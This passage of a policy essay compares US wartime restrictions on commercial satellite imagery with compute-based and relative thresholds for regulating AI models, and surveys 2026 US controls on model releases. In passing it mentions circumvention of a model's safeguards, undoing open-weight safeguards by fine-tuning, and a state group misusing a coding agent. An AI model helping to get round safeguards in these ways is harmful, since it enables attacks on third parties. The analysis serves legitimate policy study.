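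A formal order might not have applied to Planet, whose satellites may be in Tier 1 and therefore exempt from shutter control. Foreign companies such as Airbus sell images at least as sharp, which suggests Tier 1. But no other commercial operator photographs the Earth as often, and officials also consider frequency, so some of Planet's satellites could be in Tier 2. To issue an order, the government would also have had to name the interest at risk and limit the restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A request does not have to meet these conditions, and it gives the company no government decision to appeal.

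The government's requests are also persuasive because it is these companies' largest customer, as Ballinger pointed out. Some operators earn as much as 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, which relayed a New York Times investigation. Defence and intelligence work is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. This doesn't prove that Planet feared losing contracts, but a company in that position has good reason to agree.

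### Place, time and customer

Planet restricted images based on the place they showed, then their age, and from April the customer's reason for wanting them. The restrictions did not depend on how detailed an image was, and Planet withheld pictures from both its sharper SkySat satellites and its coarser PlanetScope ones. Vantor's controls depend on the place and the customer.

A delay suits a war better than a limit on detail does. Unlike the air bases that Kyl had worried about, a ship or a mobile air-defence battery may be gone within hours, so a sharp picture of where it stood two weeks ago is of little use. Coarse images can also reveal a lot. The New York Times showed Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon using Copernicus images, which are less detailed than those of the leading commercial satellites. A resolution limit strict enough to hide that damage would have removed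 most of the useful images of the region.

### The case for withholding, and the case against

Fear for American troops was reasonable. An Iranian drone killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait at the start of the war, and Iran later hit many of the bases in the region. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that nobody should want adversaries choosing targets from commercial images. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem, and he was not sure the indefinite hold added anything.

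The one possible defence of a longer hold is that images of damage show an attacker which strikes worked and which targets to hit again, and a damaged radar may take months to repair. But withholding the images helps only if Iran has no other way to see the damage, and Iran published its own satellite images of more than a hundred strikes. News organisations reported that it was also getting targeting data from Russia and images from China. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite images. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company.

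Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, which now runs the licensing system, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places covered by the American companies' hold. Commerce had described the same problem in 2020 when it exempted Tier 1 satellites from shutter control.

Journalists and investigators lost more from the restrictions than Iran did. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed reports that the United States was responsible. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet's images helped reporters document the damage at a site they could not visit, and that a US military investigation later concluded that an American missile had hit the school. If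 the strike had come a few weeks later, Planet would have withheld those images. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that outside checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after an attack, while accounts still conflict. Even Planet's original four-day delay would have covered that whole period.

Investigators found substitutes, but they were slower and less certain. The Washington Post counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. Its reporters started from Iran's published images and checked them against older Planet pictures and coarser Copernicus ones. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that the Iranian pictures were genuine. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reported in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal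 the impact of its strikes* that the restrictions made it harder to identify destroyed buildings in Gaza and the weapons used on them.

Some critics think the purpose was concealment. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who is now trying to launch a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists, said he would like to believe that the government only wanted to protect troops, but he did not. Lair suspected that embarrassing images had prompted the hold. Both were guessing at motives, and the agencies involved have not given their reasons. The July release included images of the war's effects in Iran, which is evidence against a plan to hide the damage permanently. But it came too late for people to check official accounts while those accounts were still being debated.

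The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs warned that this could give officials more leverage over what the companies release. If the plan attaches restrictions to government contracts, it could apply to Tier 1 operators, which shutter control cannot cover, but not to Chinese sellers.

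## Where the comparison with AI thresholds holds and where it fails

No published argument about AI thresholds appears to have used the Kyl–Bingaman limit or satellite licensing as a model. The two fields are comparable because in both, officials restrict a technology while suppliers outside their control keep improving it. The nearest published parallel concerns navigation satellites. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems in response.

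### Thresholds based on computation

Most AI laws with a numerical trigger use a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number before training starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that more computation has also generally produced more capable models, and that few companies could afford the largest training runs, so regulators could concentrate on those few.

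| Rule | Threshold | How it changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Commerce was to write replacements | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission must update it as technology changes | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | A state department recommends changes yearly from 2027; legislators decide | In force |
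| US export rule on model weights (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with an exemption tied to the best open-weight model | The exemption grows as open models improve | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that number. The number stands in for a relative test, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Section 1064 similarly combines a relative test in the statute with a fixed number that companies follow day to day. Caputo expects the EU number to matter more than its status as a presumption suggests, since it gives officials a clear cutoff when they cannot test every model.

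The European Commission can change its threshold but has no fixed date for doing so, while California's Department of Technology has a yearly deadline but can only make recommendations. The satellite limit became outdated because officials had the power to change it but faced no enforceable deadline, so the European arrangement is at greater risk of the same problem than California's.

### Why compute thresholds age

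Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. At the slowest rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about two years and a month. At the fastest rate, that would happen in about seven months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a halving every eight months, which is close to the slowest rate.

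Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation during use, so that it can reason at greater length or produce many answers and pick the best. This adds nothing to the training total, so *Beyond Training* (2026) treats it as a separate loophole in training thresholds. Counting computation during use would not solve the problem for long, because better methods also reduce the amount needed.

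*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other routes. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can produce similar abilities with much less computation. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original.

An outdated compute threshold is usually too loose, because dangerous models can fall below it, whereas the 2-metre satellite limit became too strict. Lowering the compute threshold helps for a while, but it brings in more companies and more harmless models. *The Closing Window* considers the possibility that a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model, in which case no threshold would be workable.

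### Thresholds that follow other models

The January 2025 export rule came closest to section 1064. It controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exclusion of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rule also exempted closed models no stronger than the best open-weight one.

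Officials never had to decide which open model was best. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

American developers could publish weights freely, so one of them could have released a stronger open model and, under the exemption, freed its competitors' closed models from the control. NOAA avoided this weakness by counting only foreign images.

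Some company safety policies contain a similar clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a comparable provision. These conditions resemble an availability finding, except that the company that wants to relax its safeguards makes the finding.

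### How far a relative limit can fall behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index. Suppose a law allowed American companies to release any model that scored no higher on this index than the best downloadable model, and the best downloadable model's score rose by 14 points a year. If officials set the limit at 150 to match the best downloadable model at the time, the top downloadable score would be 164 after one year and 178 after two. If officials updated the limit every two years, it would be 28 points too low just before each update and 14 points too low on average.

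A slow review widens the gap. If officials relied on year-old evidence, as they might after a review as long as NOAA's in 2017–18, the limit would start 14 points behind and end 42 points behind. A quarterly update based on fresh evidence would keep it within 3.5 points. The satellite licensing office already promises to update its tier thresholds at least quarterly, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*.

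If the best open model were six months behind the best closed one, it would score 7 points lower. A limit 28 points out of date would therefore stop American companies from releasing models much weaker than those anyone could download. The example assumes steady progress, and index points do not measure danger, so a 14-point rise could include a large improvement in hacking or almost none.

British and American government testers measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on 41 recent software flaws, against 24% for the previous best open model. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, on about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. On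 a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven.

Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap on hacking tasks is real but narrowing. If it keeps narrowing, a limit based on the July results would soon be too strict.

### The argument from availability elsewhere

As foreign satellites improved, the Aerospace Corporation argued in a 2017 passage quoted by Al-Shabaka that policymakers had to reconsider whether limits on the best American images "still make sense". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly argues that AI developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available, which is increasingly Chinese. The full argument is that the limit should rise because restricting domestic companies prevents little harm when other suppliers already offer the capability.

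Whether others offer a capability depends partly on how reliable it has to be. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which would probably fail NOAA's "readily and consistently available" test. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt on a similar simulated network at about £65, using the best public model of early 2026. Ten attempts would therefore cost about £650, which almost any criminal group could afford.

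The testers also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum ability. An ordinary customer would have met refusals, so the gap between what an attacker could get from open and closed models was probably smaller than the gap in their scores. A relative threshold based on maximum ability would overlook the effect of these safeguards.

Restricting domestic companies can still prevent harm after a foreign equivalent appears, if the domestic product is cheaper or easier to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Few people could run it at home, although they could rent it from a hosting company. More suppliers would also lower the price and bring in more users. A similar argument supports keeping detailed images of Israel behind a foreign seller's application process.

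The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Nobody can monitor a model running on the attacker's own computers, so a restriction that drives attackers from a monitored American service to an open Chinese model could make them harder to catch. The restriction also deprives defenders of the capabilities it covers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

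Even where a restriction prevents little harm, governments could agree on a common limit instead of raising their own, as Kyl had wanted with France and Russia. A limit that follows rivals can also keep rising, because each supplier cites another. Suppose two companies may each release a model up to 3 index points stronger than the other's latest, because officials treat a difference that small as measurement error. After ten alternating releases, the best model could be 30 points stronger than at the start without either company breaking the rule. A rival's model justifies raising the limit only if the rival would have released it anyway.

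### Where the technologies differ

NOAA could check sellers' claims about image detail to within a few centimetres. AI testers have no comparable measure of danger, and even a narrow test leaves wide uncertainty. A model that fails all 41 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Models with similar programming ability can also differ greatly in hacking ability, so a single limit would fit at least one of those abilities badly.

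Coarsening an image is also far more predictable than weakening a model. Averaging the pixels of a 0.3-metre image to 2 metres removes all the fine detail from the customer's copy. A model's safeguards are less dependable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July tests, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can undo an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

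A developer cannot recall weights after people have downloaded them, as Khawam (2026) also notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A satellite company cannot recall a sold image either, but it can withhold the next one, and a picture of a moving target soon loses its value, while a downloaded model keeps working. Officials should therefore treat doubtful cases differently, because they can tighten a loose limit for future images but cannot undo the release of weights.

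Whether access is permanent also affects what counts as available. NOAA did not count images from countries whose governments restrict sales, because the supply might stop. R Street reports that Beijing may restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a policy could keep future models from overseas users, but they would still have the ones they had already downloaded.

Perhaps the largest difference is that Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, whereas South Korea and France did not build their satellites from American images. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that senior Trump administration officials have increasingly complained about this practice. If distillation explains much of a foreign model's ability, restricting American models could also slow their foreign competitors,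 so the availability of foreign models is weaker evidence that the restriction is futile. How much distillation contributes is disputed. Restrictions can also encourage other countries to build their own systems, as those on GPS did.

### American controls on model releases in 2026

The US government restricted several AI models in 2026 without publishing a threshold. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. An executive order of 2 June called for voluntary government review before release and stated that it did not create a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, the order also laid the basis for a government test to determine when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous.

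On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos or its more widely used model, Fable. The order reportedly came after someone found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

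On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, a softer form of control than the order to Anthropic. On 8 July, Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice. The timing supports both readings, since OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the order to Anthropic. Planet Labs had likewise withheld its wartime images after a government request, though no public order came before that request.

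The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly, because a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks may do serious damage before officials finish a formal rule. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. But the June order covered every foreign person in the world, whereas shutter control is supposed to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. The government also published no criteria for the order.

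The administration finalised its voluntary review framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. If "frontier" has its usual meaning, the framework covers models that match or exceed the best current ones. This threshold is relative, but it depends on the leading models whether or not anyone can download them. A closed American model could therefore need review even if an equally capable open model were already available.

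Axios reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Developers have to do that work before release because weights cannot be recalled.

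Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed security tests classified while publishing an evolving computing or capability threshold. Developers would know whether they faced review but not how to pass it. Officials would still have to update the public threshold every few months, and a published schedule would let developers see when an update was late.
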